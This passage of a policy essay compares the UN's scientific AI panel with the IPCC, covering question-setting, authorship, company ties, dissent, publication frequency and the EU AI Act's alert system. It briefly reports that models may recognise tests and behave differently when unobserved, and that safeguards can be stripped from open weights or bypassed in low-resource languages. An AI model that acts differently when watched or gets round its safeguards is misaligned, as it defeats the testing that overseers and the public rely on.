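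The history of ozone supports caution about both acting too early and waiting too long. A government that restricted CFCs in 1980 would have looked rash in 1983, after scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, and far-sighted by 1988. Nobody could have known in 1983 which way the evidence would go. While the evidence is this uncertain, rules that governments can easily change, and that produce information in the meantime, are easier to justify than a permanent ban. But such rules work only if the harm builds up slowly enough for governments to respond to what they learn.

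### Where AI may be easier

AI is easier to experiment on than the climate. Researchers can give the same model the same task a thousand times, change one condition and see what happens, whereas climate scientists can't rerun the twentieth century without coal. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, people and models had played more than a million games on the ARC-AGI-3 test, and the organisers had a record of every AI run, including the model's written reasoning. Assessors can therefore settle some disputes in days, when similar ones in ecology would take years. This advantage is shrinking, however, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently outside tests.

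Only a few companies matter in AI, which also makes it more like CFCs than fossil fuels. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that the United States produced about 65% of notable new models in 2024 and China about 24%. A small number of models underlie products used by billions of people, so a safeguard or a fault in one developer's model can affect users in many countries at once. DuPont's change of position on CFCs had a similarly wide effect.

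The comparison with CFCs is weaker for open-weight models. DuPont could stop making CFCs, but an AI company can't recall a model once it has released the weights, or stop people who have the model from copying it. Anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards.

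## How should AI risk assessments be designed?

The founders of an AI assessment have to decide who asks the questions, who writes the answers, how companies take part and how to show disagreement. They also have to decide how often to publish, whether to compare policies and what governments must do with the result. The UN AI panel is the best example to study, because the governments that created it had the IPCC as a model and rejected several of its arrangements.

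### The UN panel's rules

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 members with three-year terms. They must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they can issue briefs on single topics whenever they see a need. The resolution contains few other procedures. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles.

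| | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | The panel's own members | A plenary, where all member governments meet |
| Governments' role in the text | None | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Main report | Every year | Every six to seven years |
| Quick publications | Briefs, with lighter review | None; special reports go through the full review |
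| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them to the UN | Authors disclose them in confidence to a standing committee |

Governments can't change the text of the AI panel's reports, but they still have power over the panel's future. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms at a review of UN digital policy in the session that begins in September 2027. The current members serve until February 2029, as Minkara notes, so they may have to write their reports knowing that governments could soon vote on whether to keep the panel.

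### Who should ask the questions?

Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report before the authors start. The UN's AI panel chooses its own topics within a broad mandate to cover AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and its co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The best evidence for involving users early comes from cases like the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments ignored because it did not address their questions. These cases are fairly consistent, but no one has tested the idea by giving two similar panels different ways of choosing questions.

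According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a bigger part in nominating experts and a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration and working rules. One argument for this is that governments are more likely to use a report that addresses their priorities and circumstances. Developing countries also depend more on the panel than rich ones do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) acknowledged that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and Iran said that developing countries must be heard, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

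Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and Britain and the EU both stressed that the panel needed independence to be trusted. They had good reason to worry. Governments have removed useful material from IPCC summaries, and a government might also want to soften findings about its own surveillance systems or its largest AI company.

A compromise would let governments influence which questions the panel studies but not what it concludes. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a version of this before the panel existed, with a council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups. But even a limited role carries risks, because governments with power only over procedure can still hold up a report. The IPCC's current deadlock, for example, is about publication dates, not science. It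 would be safer to give every government 60 days to submit questions, require the panel to explain publicly which ones it took up, and fix the publication date in advance. This would meet part of the developing countries' request without giving anyone a veto.

### Who should write the report?

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. He then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, including two each from the United States and China.

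A panel this small can represent many countries or have many specialists on each subject, but not both. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from child safety to economics, so there are fewer than six members for each. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* mentions cybersecurity in only one of its short biographies, although other members may have worked on it. By comparison, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, and a full IPCC assessment has hundreds of authors. The UN panel can consult outsiders only informally. Letting it appoint outside specialists as named chapter authors would add expertise without changing the balance among its members.

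UN staff also help to write the reports. Governments wanted the UN to provide only logistics, Oweke says, partly because UN agencies compete for control of AI policy. Governments were also unwilling to give the job to the UN's digital office, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the UN's university helped with drafting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafters also answer to the panel on substance. Nobody has shown that UN staff influenced the findings, but outsiders can't check because the panel has not published its drafts.

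National ties cause suspicion too. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, even though members promise not to take instructions from any government. The early complaints about the IPCC's authors suggest that governments care who writes a report, but there is much less evidence that changing the authors makes governments act on it.

### How should companies take part?

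Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry with these members. They might know things that academics don't, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution doesn't oblige their employers to share confidential test results. The panel also has nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies whose models it most needs to understand.

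Excluding company staff would also have drawbacks. One of the panel's eight African members leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and in many countries a large share of AI specialists work in industry. The ozone technology panels relied on company experts and wrote accurate reports. The IPCC also accepts company experts, and Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil has worked on several of its reports. But one oil company scientist among hundreds of authors has less influence than one member in a group of 40.

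Disclosure makes company ties easier to judge. UN panel members must declare their interests when nominated and keep the declarations up to date, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, while the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings. They want the panel to publish full declarations and members to withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict. They also asked for the amounts and conditions of the panel's funding, which came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They proposed pooling the money so that no donor could be linked to a particular report.

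The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even if its authors are competent. The malaria interviews support this. Some advisers distrusted sound trials because they saw the researchers as advocates. An AI assessment could reduce the problem by taking evidence from companies and letting them correct errors in public, while keeping their employees out of the final judgements. That arrangement is mostly untested, and it would fail if companies refused to supply the evidence.

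### How should a report show disagreement?

The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points members disputed or how many disagreed. Suppose a panel wrote that AI agents may soon find software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Of its 40 members, 22 might expect this within two years, 10 might expect it later, and 8 might think defenders will benefit more. A minister deciding whether to fund security this year needs that breakdown.

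IPCC authors can describe competing interpretations, and they express probability with a fixed scale of words, on which "likely" means at least 66%. A 2014 experiment in 24 countries by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people understood these terms more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words. The experiment tested ordinary readers' understanding, so it does not show that officials make better decisions when they see the numbers.

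Showing dissent can make a report easier to dismiss. The 9/11 Commission's unanimity made it politically safer for politicians to support its recommendations, and a company that dislikes a finding will quote whoever voted against it. But hiding disagreement is probably riskier for an AI panel. Many of the experts already disagree in public, so opponents will find the dissenters anyway and can then accuse the panel of concealing them.

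In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes a different way to find out what experts agree on. NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that many groups produce evidence about AI and a few efforts, such as the safety report, summarise it, but nobody runs a proper process for reaching agreement. He thinks international summits are too political for this, while NeurIPS has the reputation and can bring the scientists together. He recommends starting with small trials that leave room for debate and uncertainty.

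Since Bommasani wrote this, the UN has created its panel, which fills part of the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also helps, since it came out of a yearly meeting where experts agree on which safety problems to research first. But neither process polls the wider field. NeurIPS could regularly survey its attendees, which would show governments how widely researchers share a view.

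NeurIPS is less suited to producing an assessment that governments accept. Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money and that companies have a large presence there, but he thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. He also calls a process legitimate if it involves scientists and is easy for them to join. A government whose researchers can't get visas or afford the trip might disagree. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of whether a hospital can install a security update, so their consensus would cover only part of what policymakers need.

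### How often should it appear?

Test scores for AI models can become outdated within months, so an assessment cycle of six or seven years is too long. The UN panel reports annually and can publish briefs between reports. The first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, came out about two months after the incident ended.

Faster assessments get less checking. The panel prepared its July report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and the hurry shows in some of the text. In a passage on AI and security flaws, the panel states that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose by 1,000%, from between 20 and 30 to 423. The actual rise from those figures is between 1,300% and 2,000%. The mistake doesn't change the panel's conclusion, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

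Before the panel existed, the AI Policy Lab (2025), a Swedish research group that includes Tucker and colleagues, proposed a separate scientific board to oversee the panel's work and provide peer review. Three outside specialists could check a brief's main claims in a week, and the panel could publish their comments and any later corrections. Nobody has compared assessments on different schedules to see which ones governments use more.

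### Should it compare policies?

An AI risk assessment can compare policies without recommending one. The IPCC, like the UN panel, is not allowed to prescribe policy, but one of its three working groups compares ways of cutting emissions, including their costs. An AI assessment can likewise estimate how much independent testing would cost, how many dangerous models it might catch and how long it would delay a release, and leave the choice to governments.

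The UN panel's preliminary report sometimes gives advice without such a comparison. It says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed. It also describes a UN platform as a promising place for talks between governments and developers, a conclusion that favors the UN itself. Either suggestion may be right, but readers can't see how it compares with the alternatives.

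Assessing policies openly gives opponents of regulation more to attack, but it also makes a report more useful, and past cases suggest it is worth doing. The ozone technology panels and the RAINS model helped negotiators by showing what could be done and what it would cost, while the US acid rain programme neglected this analysis and had little influence. But those assessors knew much more about chemicals and power stations than anyone yet knows about AI safeguards, so early comparisons of AI policies would need to give wide ranges.

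### What should happen after publication?

Governments have no duty to respond to the UN panel's report. But in 2027 the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI. This gives the panel's next report a specific use, although the understandings will not be binding.

The EU has a stronger link between expert assessment and regulation. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it should be classed as having "systemic risk", which would subject it to the strictest rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model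 and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The European Commission limited its scientific panel to 60 experts and, unlike the UN, wants them to be independent of every AI provider (*Scientific panel of independent experts*, 2025). The experts also help develop benchmarks and advise on which models count as systemic risks. They have less control over their procedures than the UN panel's members because their secretariat must agree to the rules (European Commission, 2025).

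It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert yet. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so even a complete absence of alerts would be weak evidence against the idea. A bigger weakness is that the act allows the Commission to respond to an alert but does not require it to. If the Commission had to publish its reasons whenever it took no action, the EU's experts would have something like the US clean air committee's right to an explanation. The experts would also attract more lobbying, which is another reason to keep company employees off the panel.

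### One assessment or two?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, argued that no single report could meet every need. It proposed that the UN produce a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved to give it legitimacy. A separate body led by independent scientists, which could work faster and in more technical depth, would report each year on the risks of the most advanced AI.

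Two assessments now exist, but they don't divide the work that way. The UN panel reports annually and keeps governments out, much like the proposed specialist body. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a larger role, through the advisers they nominate. Because Bengio helps to lead both, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

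It would make sense to divide the work more clearly between the safety report and the UN panel. The report could concentrate on what advanced models can do, and the panel could use questions from governments to examine what that means for countries at different levels of development. Pouget and Dennis's argument fits the history of the IPCC and the ozone panels well, but nobody has yet tried their division of labour for AI.

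### A worked example: AI and hacking

An assessment of how much AI helps hackers might have three intended users. A US legislator has to decide whether to support a bill requiring tests before companies release new models. The EU's AI Office has to decide whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards. A government with no AI industry can't control what developers release, and has to decide how to protect its hospitals and power grid.

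The UN panel's report already covers this subject. In early 2026 the best models could reproduce 83.1% of the known software flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These striking results don't answer any of the three users' questions. Much of the evidence also came from developers. A review of it by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in models' ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

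The researcher Luca Righetti suggests starting from the result that would persuade policy makers and working backwards to a test, as described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). For example, assessors could recruit 200 people with basic security training and ask each to break into a copy of a hospital network. Half of them, chosen at random, would have an AI model to help.

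Suppose 8% succeed without AI and 32% with it (all these results are invented). The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 35. The assessors then repeat the test on a network with all security updates installed, and the success rate with AI falls to 12%. The legislator learns how much a release could help inexperienced attackers, the AI Office gets evidence about a named model, and the third government learns that installing updates would prevent most of the break-ins that used AI. But the test leaves out expert hackers and attacks by AI agents working alone, so it can't measure the whole risk.

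The table shows how each design choice would probably affect the three users' judgements. These are predictions from the theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy, not measurements.

| Choice | US legislator | EU AI Office | Government with no AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users submit questions first | More salient: covers the bill | More salient: covers a named model | More salient and legitimate: covers its old software and languages |
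| Security specialists write it, outside the UN | More credible; more legitimate to critics of the UN | More credible | More credible, but less legitimate than a UN report |
| Companies supply models but have no vote | More credible; less legitimate to allies of the industry | More credible and legitimate | More credible and legitimate |
| Report gives numbers and names dissenters | More credible; less salient if the dispute looks unresolved | More credible: shows which findings a developer could challenge | More credible; less salient if it has no staff to weigh the dispute |
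| Updates follow each major model | More salient if one arrives before the vote | More salient; less credible if rushed | Less salient if it can't keep up with them |
| Report compares policies | More salient; less legitimate to opponents of regulation | Slightly more salient: the law already sets its options | More salient if it covers cheap defences |
| Users must reply within 90 days | Less legitimate if Congress sees it as interference | More salient: it must address each finding | Less legitimate if it had no say in the duty |

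The hardest choice is who should run the assessment. Many governments without an AI industry would trust the UN most, but the United States voted against the UN panel, and a legislator who agrees with that vote might ignore the panel's report. One solution is for a group of national testing institutes to run the experiment and publish the results. The UN panel and a congressional committee could then interpret them separately, so the governments and the legislator would have the same data without having to accept each other's preferred organisation.

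Secrecy creates another conflict, because assessors can't publish instructions for hacking into a hospital, but the AI Office needs the details to confront a developer. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. If only rich countries saw the full results, other governments could reasonably call the process unfair. Those governments could choose a few specialists of their own to inspect the full results under the same confidentiality rules.

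The third government also needs to know whether a model's safeguards work in its national language, which American and European assessors might overlook. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's November brief, notes that people can bypass safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. A model that refuses to help a hacker in English might therefore help in the national language. Testing this would be cheap, and might also reveal a weakness that matters to the other two users, because an attacker anywhere could translate a request into that language.

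### Which features matter most?

The features are ranked by how much each seems likely to help governments use an AI assessment. The order is a judgement, because the kind of evidence differs between features.

1. Start with a decision that a particular user expects to make, and finish before it. This rests on cases, including the late acid rain assessment and the biodiversity report that nobody had requested.
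2. Write findings that officials can add to an existing law, standard or routine. This rests on cases and on the comparison of letters in US cities, which was not a randomised test of this feature.
3. Let governments help choose the questions, but leave the answers to the experts. This rests on cases, mainly the IPCC and the biodiversity assessments.
4. Compare policies and their costs without choosing one. This rests on cases, especially the ozone technology panels and the RAINS model.
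5. Explain the findings in person to people with the power to act. This rests on a randomised test with Brazilian mayors, although it concerned a cheap measure that nobody opposed.
6. Require the user to give public reasons for rejecting a finding. This rests on cases such as the EPA's limit on fine particles, and on argument for AI.
7. Take evidence from companies, publish every member's interests and keep company staff out of the final judgements. This rests mostly on argument, and the success of the ozone panels counts partly against it.
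8. Put numbers beside words such as "likely", and show who disagrees. Tests support the numbers as a way to help readers understand, but the case for naming dissenters rests on argument.
9. Publish every year, with short briefs that outsiders check quickly. This rests on argument, supported by measurements of how fast AI models improve.
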